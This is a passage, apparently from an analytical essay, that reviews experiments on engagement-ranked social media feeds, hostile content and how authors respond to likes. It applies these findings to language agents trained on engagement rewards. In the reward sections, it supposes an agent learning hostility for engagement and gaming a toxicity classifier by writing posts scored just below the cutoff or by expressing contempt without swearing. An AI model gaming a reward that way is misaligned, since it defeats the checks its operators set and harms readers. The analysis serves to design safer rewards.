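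Turning the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization or partisanship; the combined measure moved by less than 0.005 SD either way. Seven weeks of the ranked feed could therefore shift someone's opinion of Zelensky without making them like Democrats any less. This suggests that the drop in warmth Milli and colleagues measured may fade, or that it doesn't build up from one session to the next. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed did change affective polarization.

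The conservative shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The direction of the shift depends on what X was promoting in 2023, when its ranked feed favoured conservative posts and political activists over news organizations. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that engagement ranking could amplify other political views elsewhere, depending on the local media and who follows whom.

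The rise in engagement is less surprising because other tests also found it. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another comparison of X's feeds, participants liked, commented and reposted more on the ranked feed, except on posts with links to news. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Twitter's own long-running test, users in the chronological group saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

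### Why turning it off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. Participants switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Those switched to the chronological feed kept the accounts they already followed, so their feeds still showed posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm.

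The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds that people would have seen at the end of the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not switch. The chronological feed that auditors use as a baseline had therefore changed during the experiment.

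This could also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had used ranked feeds for years before Guess and colleagues took them away. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) make the same point about all experiments that remove something in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stop for a week, they will still speak the language, but that does not show the app taught them nothing.

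The table fits this explanation, because people who gained the algorithm ended up with political views close to those of people who had it all along. But the match could be a coincidence, since seven weeks is a short time to close a gap that might have taken years to develop.

The data on followed accounts fit this explanation less well. About 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed followed any conservative account, compared with 12 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed. Among people who had used the ranked feed from the start, the figure was about 10 percent. If years of recommendations had filled their lists with conservative accounts, that figure should have been higher. But the measure only records whether someone follows at least one such account, and fewer than half of the participants shared their lists, so it is weak evidence either way.

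The two groups may also have differed before the experiment. People on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. For example, someone who wants control over their feed might react more strongly to losing it.

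Experiments in which people quit a platform offer another test of the explanation, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization in one experiment. In another, quitting before the 2020 election reduced participants' reported support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a third, in which quitting Facebook increased hostility toward other groups. Together, these experiments give the explanation little support.

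If following does make the effect last, a language agent would need the ranker to promote its posts only until it had built a following. An account that gains 50,000 followers while the ranker promotes its angry posts can still reach many of them through the chronological feed after the ranker's weights change, though it would grow more slowly.

### The missing response from authors

All of these experiments change what some people read but leave almost everything people write unchanged. The Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants, and Iyer puts the number of active American adult users whose politics Meta could estimate at 208 million, so about one in 9,000 users took part. A local news page with 9,000 readers would have had one participant among them on average, possibly in the comparison group, so its editor had no reason to write differently.

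Let F(r, s) be the share of hostile posts in a typical feed, where r is the ranking method and s is the supply of posts that authors produce. The full effect of ranking a platform by engagement is

F(ranked, s₁) − F(chronological, s₀)

where s₁ is what authors write when the platform ranks by engagement and s₀ is what they would write if everyone had a chronological feed. This splits into two parts:

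[F(ranked, s₁) − F(chronological, s₁)] + [F(chronological, s₁) − F(chronological, s₀)]

The experiments measure the first part. The second part, the supply response, cancels out of the comparison because both groups read posts from s₁. With invented numbers, hostile posts might make up 12 percent of a ranked feed and 8 percent of a chronological feed on the same platform. After a year without ranking, authors might write fewer hostile posts, and the chronological feed's share might fall to 5 percent. The experiment would measure an effect of 4 percentage points when the full effect was 7. The error can also go the other way. If a ranker rewards careful posts, authors may write more of them, and an experiment will miss that benefit.

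Gauthier and colleagues' design has this problem too. Participants on the chronological feed still read posts written for a platform where most users had the ranked feed.

Users also affect one another. A participant with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, which those friends may have found through their ranked feeds. The usual analysis of a randomized experiment assumes that one person's result does not depend on the treatment others receive. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this assumption fails on social media, and that researchers would have to assign whole social networks to the same feed for it to hold. They know of no experiment that has done so.

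Longer experiments would also need to measure effects on authors and friends. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, but measured only the effects on those users as viewers. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) likewise notes that a test of a new ranking can be valid for viewers and still give the wrong answer for the people who produce the posts.

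Simulations can change the feed for everyone at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The model has one stage for what each user sees and another for what they retweet. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, the audiences of different accounts overlapped more in every run, a network-wide change that an experiment on individuals would miss. Retweets fell slightly on average.

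Even this simulation leaves out how politicians and outlets would change what they post in response to the algorithm. It fixes each one's number of posts at the level in the real data and does not represent the content of the posts. Users in the model also cannot start retweeting an account they did not retweet the month before. Pisani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation captures people's immediate response, not how people who post and their audiences adapt later.

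These experiments leave out how authors adapt to a feed algorithm, which matters most for a language agent because the agent is an author. Guess and colleagues found that sorting the same posts differently for three months had no detectable effect on polarization. That result provides little evidence about what would happen if the posts themselves changed because thousands of agents were learning which ones drew replies. Human authors had already adapted to ranked feeds by 2020, but agents could add a new round of adaptation that no experiment from 2020 or 2023 could have included.

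A feed algorithm's effect on what gets written should be easier to measure in agents than in people. Researchers can't erase what journalists have already learned about which headlines do well, but a developer can train two copies of the same model on the same topics, rewarding one with engagement from a ranked feed and the other with engagement from a chronological feed. The developer can then compare what they write. This test would be too small to show what happens when many agents compete for the same readers. An agent that gets replies by being the only angry account in a calm discussion of school budgets may get far fewer once a hundred others do the same. Training could then push all of them toward something harsher or something else.

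## Experiments that remove or re-rank hostile posts

Switching a feed's ranking on or off changes every kind of content at once, so it cannot show how much engagement depends on hostile posts. Some researchers have isolated their effect by using browser extensions that hide, move or replace posts on the platforms' own pages. If people use a platform much less once hostile posts disappear, training a system to raise engagement strongly rewards it for supplying them.

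### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at Americans on desktop computers. Their browser extension recorded two weeks of ordinary use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from about half of the participants, chosen at random. A program scored each text for toxicity, and the extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, a score that roughly means three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. This removed 6.6 percent of what the platforms served and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent.

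The table shows how engagement changed compared with the control group. Asterisks mark changes that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time | −9.2%* | −1.5% | −6.8%* |
| Advertisements served | −27%* | −5.7% | Not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −24%* | −13%* | Not measured |
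| Likes, posts and reposts | −10% | +4% | +36% |

(The large YouTube figure in the last row starts from less than one action every two days.)

When the extension hides a post in a feed, the next one moves up to fill the gap, so hiding 5 percent of posts need not reduce the time users spend on the platform. On Facebook, it reduced that time by 9 percent. On Twitter, where the extension hid the most, the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero.

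How much engagement falls also depends on how it is measured. People opened fewer comment sections on both platforms, but they did not clearly like or repost less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that this is because a like, unlike a click, is visible to others, who may read it as an endorsement. Rewarding an agent for clicks would therefore encourage toxicity more than rewarding it for likes.

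When participants saw less toxic content, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social and messaging sites, so a platform that removes toxic posts may lose some of its users' time to competitors that keep such posts.

These estimates are less certain than their reported significance levels suggest. When the researchers accounted for similarity between the same person's days, the drop in their overall engagement index was significant only at the 10 percent level. The experiment also had no comparison group for whom the extension hid posts at random, so altering the feed, regardless of which posts were hidden, could explain some of the drop. A follow-up study, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Perception of browser extension*, hides random Facebook posts to test whether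 the resulting delays affect people's experience.

A separate survey experiment avoids that problem. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked 4,120 people to transcribe social media posts and recorded whether they also opened the comments, which earned them nothing. Some people saw a post expressing hatred of Black people, and others saw the same post about Mondays. The racist version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, but they found it less entertaining and asked for 62 cents more to transcribe 100 similar posts. The 62-cent difference is not significant without the pilot data. A profane insult raised clicks by 2.8 points over a polite version, which was not significant, and people found the insult more entertaining.

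The racist post fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which content can hook an impulsive reader without being worth the time. One post is limited evidence about hateful content in general, but it shows that clicks and enjoyment can move in opposite directions.

### Moving hostile posts up or down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted political hostility instead of toxicity. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts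 made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Participants used their feeds as usual for the first three days. For the remaining week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both estimates are imprecise. In surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4. These changes had faded by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

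The two effects are similar in size, even though the first group's feeds changed much more. By the averages Piccardi and colleagues report, a participant would normally see about 17 hostile posts a day. The first group saw roughly 15 fewer, and the second saw roughly four more. The similarity may be due to chance or to the choice of inserted posts, which matched the reader's own politics. If the similarity is real, adding a few hostile posts can have as large an effect as removing many, which would be worrying for language agents because they add posts.

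A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that the study helps explain the mixed results of earlier large experiments. The researcher says that changing only which political views people see often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The researcher also cautions that the experiment ran during a heated phase of the election. Participants' feeds had to be at least 5 percent political, so people who rarely see politics may react differently.

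Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes, reposts or replies, and they conclude that any effect on engagement would be small. Their figures are also consistent with a larger effect. People liked 4.15 percent of posts when the extension moved hostile ones down, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, a drop of about a sixth. When it added hostile posts, the rate was 5.46 percent, compared with 4.48 percent for controls. Reposts changed in the same direction. A difference of a sixth would matter to a platform, but this experiment was too small to establish it.

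In other data from the study, political posts drew more engagement than nonpolitical ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. This suggests that hostility isn't the main reason people engage. An optimizer trained on these reactions might first learn to favor political content and then gain nothing more from insults.

### Five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether better posts could take the place of hostile ones. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election, although participants had only three to four months of altered feeds before the final survey. The alternatives worked as follows:

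- **Uprank bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank bridging, downrank toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
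- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add news** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed.

Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The researchers' index combines warmth ratings with questions about having friends in each party. On the warmth ratings alone, the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, and this change was significant only at the 10 percent level.

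The next table gives the results for each method. Asterisks again mark significance at the 5 percent level. "Experience" is an index of whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or come across something bad on the platforms.

| Method | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
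| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues report that, pooled across all five methods, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures match the paper's separate results for the two bridging methods almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of the results for all five methods gives −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The pooled figures therefore probably describe only the two bridging methods, and the gain on X across all five may be less than half as large as reported.

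The methods in the first two rows differ only in whether they also move toxic content down, so comparing them gives the closest estimate of the effect of hostility alone. Moving toxic content down reduced time spent by about 0.06 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.03 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.33 on X. The paper does not test these differences, and those on Facebook and Reddit are well within the margin of error. Still, most of the time lost on Facebook seems to come from the other changes to the feed's order rather than from moving toxic posts down.

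The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why X differed from the other platforms. In both this experiment and the one by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people spent less time on Facebook when it was less toxic, but neither experiment found a clear drop in time spent on X. Perhaps X's ranker was already further from maximizing time spent. In 2023 it weighted replies heavily, and people can reply often without staying long.

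The less polarizing feeds lowered the experience index by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of the news and stereotype methods, which added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. General trust in other people rose slightly. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it.

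### How far to trust a small effect

Many people dropped out of the experiment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and answered a survey, and only 3,739 surveys came back in the final wave. The new rankings cannot have caused the early departures, because every participant saw the normal feed for at least the first two weeks. Later response rates were similar across the groups. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have created the effect, but people who keep a research extension for months may react differently from those who remove it.

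The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants averaged under six minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. Their phones showed the usual feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed every feed, partly because people would adapt what they post. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The effect on polarization is also only 2.25 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.02). The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes, and this result would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. It is somewhat reassuring that all five methods produced effects in the same direction. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the effect shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. It stayed at 0.027 SD when they excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week.

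Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties. Part of the 1.5 came from people feeling cooler toward their own side.

### A few users and their idea of everyone else

Brady, Finkel and colleagues (2026) did not need browser extensions for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, because Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds. They assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to politically extreme users who post often.

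The engagement feed contained 13 to 17 percent more toxic content than the chronological feed, and up to 79 percent more moral outrage after the election.

The engagement feed made people's beliefs about what others find acceptable less accurate, by about 5 points on the survey's scale. Perhaps surprisingly, people underestimated how much toxic political content their peers would tolerate. After the election, the engagement feed also raised perceived dislike of the other side by about 4.5 points and of one's own side by about 3.5. The alternative feed improved accuracy without significantly changing animosity.

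Only 13.6 percent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the top 5 percent of participants, about 100 people in a sample of 2,000, produced three quarters of that engagement. An agent that learns from total reactions to toxic posts would mostly learn the tastes of this small group.

After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky less with the engagement feed, while the alternative feed kept enjoyment steady or raised it. In *Study*, Brady told MediaCat that the supposed trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated". The experiment supports this only weakly, because people can engage with a feed without enjoying it. The study also required participants to use Bluesky in certain ways for the full eight weeks, which gave dissatisfied people a reason to stay.

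It is also unclear which part of the alternative feed helped. Its design included filters that reduced toxicity and promoted constructive dialogue, although Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, that the feed makes no top-down decisions about content. The results therefore do not show what would happen if a platform only reduced the reach of its loudest users.

*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues found a clearer conflict between what people like and what helps them. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and answered again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five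 ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they were expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

Posts approved by the reader's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated them more insightful. Posts approved by both sides sometimes increased agreement, and posts chosen for accuracy improved factual judgments.

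This test was brief, used tiny feeds, and was more about agreement with one's own side than about hostility. But it suggests that replacing clicks with quality ratings would not be enough to correct an agent. Like ranking by stated preference on Twitter, this change could show people more of what their own side already believes.

### Cheap to give up, easy to find

These experiments may show that hostility is only one of several routes to engagement, and that an optimizer can do without it and lose little. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested support this, especially on X, where people spent more time on the platform when toxic posts were moved down. The experiments may instead show that hostility adds enough engagement at the margin that an optimizer will learn to use it unless something stops it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' finding that people spent less time and clicked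 less when hostile posts were hidden supports this.

The readings are compatible. In the earlier invented example, a post h SD more hostile than average gains 0.2h − 0.05h² SD of engagement. The gain peaks at 0.20 when h = 2. Reducing h from 2 to 1 lowers the gain to 0.15, so an operator can remove half of the extra hostility and lose a quarter of the extra engagement. Yet an optimizer that starts at h = 0 will raise h to 2, because engagement increases with each step up to that point.

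Experiments on platforms mostly start near the top of such a curve, because companies have already tuned their rankers. They can show that the first reductions in hostility lose little engagement, but not that a new agent would gain none by becoming hostile. An optimizer with more data than the researchers could also detect and exploit a difference that was not statistically significant in their experiment. If two styles of post really drew likes at 4.15 and 4.96 percent, about 11,000 independent views of each would usually distinguish them. An operator with many accounts could collect that many quickly.

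### Rewards for a language agent

If hostility is cheap to give up, an operator can penalize it and keep most of the engagement:

reward = engagement − λ × hostility

λ sets the size of the penalty. In the invented example, the agent's best choice is h = 2 − 10λ. Setting λ to 0.1 halves the extra hostility, and setting it to 0.2 brings the agent's hostility back to average.

If additional hostility raises engagement, an engagement reward that ignores hostility will still encourage it, so the penalty has to remain in place for as long as training continues. The penalty also has to be hard for the agent to evade. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that their classifier may react too strongly to swearing, but in their survey the hateful post without profanity raised clicks the most. An agent trained against such a classifier could learn to express contempt without swearing.

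A fixed cutoff also gives an agent an incentive to write posts that score just below it. The milder posts in the survey scored 0.28 and 0.29 on a widely used toxicity scale, just under the 0.3 limit from the field experiment, so an agent penalized only above that limit would lose nothing by writing similar posts. A penalty that rises with the score removes that incentive, though it can't help with hostility that the classifier misses.

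The operator can also choose signals that favour hostility less. The evidence suggests that likes are better than clicks in this respect, although likes still reward political posts. Limiting how much each reader can contribute to the reward would keep a small group of people who enjoy toxic posts from dominating it.

Using a language model to predict which posts readers will like is risky. The "diverse approval" method used GPT-4o-mini to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would find engaging. It was the only one of the five methods that reduced time on X, where people also liked, shared and commented less. Part of the reason may be that it showed everyone posts from the same pool, whatever their interests. But the team had not systematically checked the model's predictions against real readers, and an agent trained on such predictions would repeat any errors in everything it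 wrote.

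## How human authors respond to engagement rewards

Human authors are the closest precedent for a language agent because they write a post, see how many likes and replies it gets, and can write the next one differently. Experiments that change people's feeds mostly leave authors out, so the evidence about them comes from sources such as counts of which words get shared, records of what people posted over months or years, and documents leaked from Facebook.

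### Moral and emotional wording

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It classed a word as moral-emotional if the word was on both an existing list of moral words and an existing list of emotional words, as "hate" is. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, after adjustment for the author's follower count and other factors. Purely moral words made little or no difference.

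This finding extends beyond anger. The table shows the change in retweets for each additional word, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Topic | All moral-emotional words | Negative ones | Positive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | +19%* | +19%* | +9% |
| Same-sex marriage | +17%* | −13%* | +92%* |
| Climate change | +24%* | +31%* | +3% |

Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time supported it, and celebratory tweets got many more retweets than condemning ones. An agent trained on these retweets might have learned to celebrate when writing about one topic and condemn people when writing about another.

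Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced these results in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of them, one about COVID-19 and one about the Mueller report. When they added the original study's controls to those two, the association remained only in the Mueller tweets. The other four collections lacked the data for the full set of controls.

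Burton and colleagues also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This meaningless count predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, and in five it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words. Tweet length may be part of the reason, since longer tweets contain more of every letter and every kind of word. They conclude that correlations in such large and noisy datasets are weak evidence, because a researcher's choice of controls and handling of outliers can change the result from positive to negative.

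Later work mostly supports the original finding, but with a smaller effect. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the study on 849,266 tweets using a preregistered plan and found an increase of 15 percent per word. Their combined estimate from 27 studies by five laboratories was 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 19 percent. Experiments avoid accidental correlations. In five experiments that Brady and Van Bavel ran with 2,498 people, adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them, though people may not share every post they say they would.

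*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. It uses a language model to label moral content in all nine earlier collections. The effect was significant in seven, and in one, moral posts got 3.7 times as many retweets as others. But the effect of labeling a whole post as moral isn't comparable with the effect of one extra word. The paper's table of older results also mixes two measures. Its figures for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 results for purely moral words, while those for COVID-19 and the Mueller report match Burton's results for moral-emotional words. It is too early to conclude that better measurement has revealed a bigger effect.

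The best current estimate is therefore a modest average increase that varies a lot by topic. This estimate doesn't show what would happen if an author changed their wording. Milli and colleagues point out that emotional posts may get more engagement because people have chosen to follow accounts that write that way. A gardening account that started posting angrily might lose readers.

### Naming the other side

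References to political opponents are much more strongly associated with sharing than moral-emotional words are. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the names of politicians from the other side and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". Each of these words was associated with about 67 percent more shares overall (41 percent for news outlets and 99 percent for members of Congress). Each moral-emotional word was associated with only 10 percent more, and words about the author's own side had no clear association with sharing on average.

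Although the paper's title refers to animosity, the study counted any mention of the other side. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet just announced that President Trump had been impeached. Famous names also tend to appear in big news, which may explain some of the extra shares but not all, because general labels alone went with 91 percent more shares. Each word about the other side also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions on Facebook, so many of these posts probably did provoke hostility. It is unclear how much of the 67 percent comes from hostility, but Piccardi and colleagues' data from X suggest it could be less than it seems, since hostile political posts there drew no more engagement than other political posts.

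The advantage of hostile posts also depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Trump and the end of Joe Biden's campaign in July 2024. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity became a stronger predictor immediately after each side's leadership came under threat. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to such changes within hours, while one trained on last year's posts would keep writing hostile ones.

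### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether authors respond when certain words are rewarded. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, which they took to include anger, disgust and contempt, and to involve blame or a wish to punish. It was right about 75 percent of the time. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 2018, and the other half about a less partisan subject, a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from a plane in 2017.

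The researchers compared how many likes and shares each person's outraged tweets received one day with how many outraged tweets that person wrote the next. They adjusted for the outrage each person had expressed over the past week and for feedback on their other tweets, because people who get more feedback of any kind tend to tweet more.

When feedback for outrage doubled, outrage rose by 2 to 3 percent the next day. Someone who normally writes one outraged tweet a day would write one extra for every 33 to 50 days of doubled feedback. Brady and colleagues note that politicians and others with large followings can receive far more than double their usual feedback. But if every doubling has the same effect, a thousandfold increase would raise outrage by only about 22 to 34 percent.

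That may understate how much people learn in total. The longer someone had been posting, the less they responded to recent feedback, perhaps because they had already adapted. Most of the learning could have happened in a person's first months on Twitter.

People also seemed to learn more reliably from success than from failure. Both groups wrote more outraged tweets after a day when such tweets did better than their recent average. After a day when they did worse than average, only the Kavanaugh group wrote fewer. Brady and colleagues suggest this is because platforms display likes prominently, while people can easily overlook a lack of them.

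People with more ideologically extreme followers and followed accounts expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, but they responded less to feedback. The researchers attribute this to norm learning. Someone who sees outrage all over their feed already knows that it is acceptable there, so they learn little from more likes. Outraged people may also seek out more extreme accounts, and these data cannot distinguish that from the influence of the accounts on them.

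To test cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, each with 120 people. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For some, nine of the 12 expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same topic, and could earn a bonus for collecting likes.

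In the first experiment, all participants earned more likes for choosing outraged tweets. Those who had seen an outraged network favoured outrage from the first choice, by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen a calm network at first preferred neutral tweets, but their odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10 percent with each choice. The rise was only 4 percent in the outraged network, which fits the weaker response to feedback in extreme networks on Twitter. It may also have been smaller because these participants were already choosing outrage so often.

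In the second experiment, tweets now earned more likes when they matched their network's norm. From these likes, people in the calm network learned to choose neutral tweets at least as fast as people in the outraged network learned to choose outraged ones.

The experiments show that feedback can change what people choose to post, but participants had more reason to seek likes than ordinary users do, because the researchers told them to maximize likes and paid them for it. Participants also picked from existing tweets instead of writing their own. These conditions resemble an agent's training more than ordinary Twitter use. Evidence for norm learning also comes from real platforms, where Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones themselves.

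### Facebook's change in 2018

Facebook provided a much larger test in January 2018, when it began ranking its News Feed for what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would improve well-being by favouring contact with friends and family over passive viewing. Documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, show that the company was also worried about engagement, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017.

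Facebook's new system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a comment of at least about five words, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN, 2021). Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a comment of that length from a stranger still earned 9 points, even if it was furious.

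Facebook had chosen these weights partly by studying authors. It surveyed more than 69,000 people about which interactions they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write if they received more feedback. The company soon received complaints about how feedback affected the content of those posts.

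*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes many of these complaints. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post on things white people are guilty of saying. The post had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

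Political parties in Europe had similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

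The people who made these statements had something to gain. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, and a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame Facebook. But admitting to becoming more negative is unflattering, and complaints from several countries are harder to dismiss than a complaint from one. Even so, the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and nobody has published the post counts that would confirm it.

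The available measurements don't establish that authors changed what they wrote in response to the new ranking. A Facebook analysis from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when they had more negative comments. This shows an incentive, but not that publishers responded to it. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* reports that angry reactions dominated many pages a year after the change, but those reactions came from readers. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent in 15 months. But that period began before the new ranking, during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which alone could explain many of the insults.

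A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that parties changed their posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimization in some way. Another spokesperson told CNN that the new system was not a "sea change", because Facebook already counted likes, comments and shares.

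The weight for emoji reactions was older than the other weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that Facebook had counted each reaction as five likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that this headline singles out anger, although "love" and "haha" had the same weight. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and in September 2020 announced internally that it would be worth nothing. That change removes the reward for angry reactions but not for angry comments, each of which could earn the post's author up to 30 points under the original weights.

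### Payments to creators

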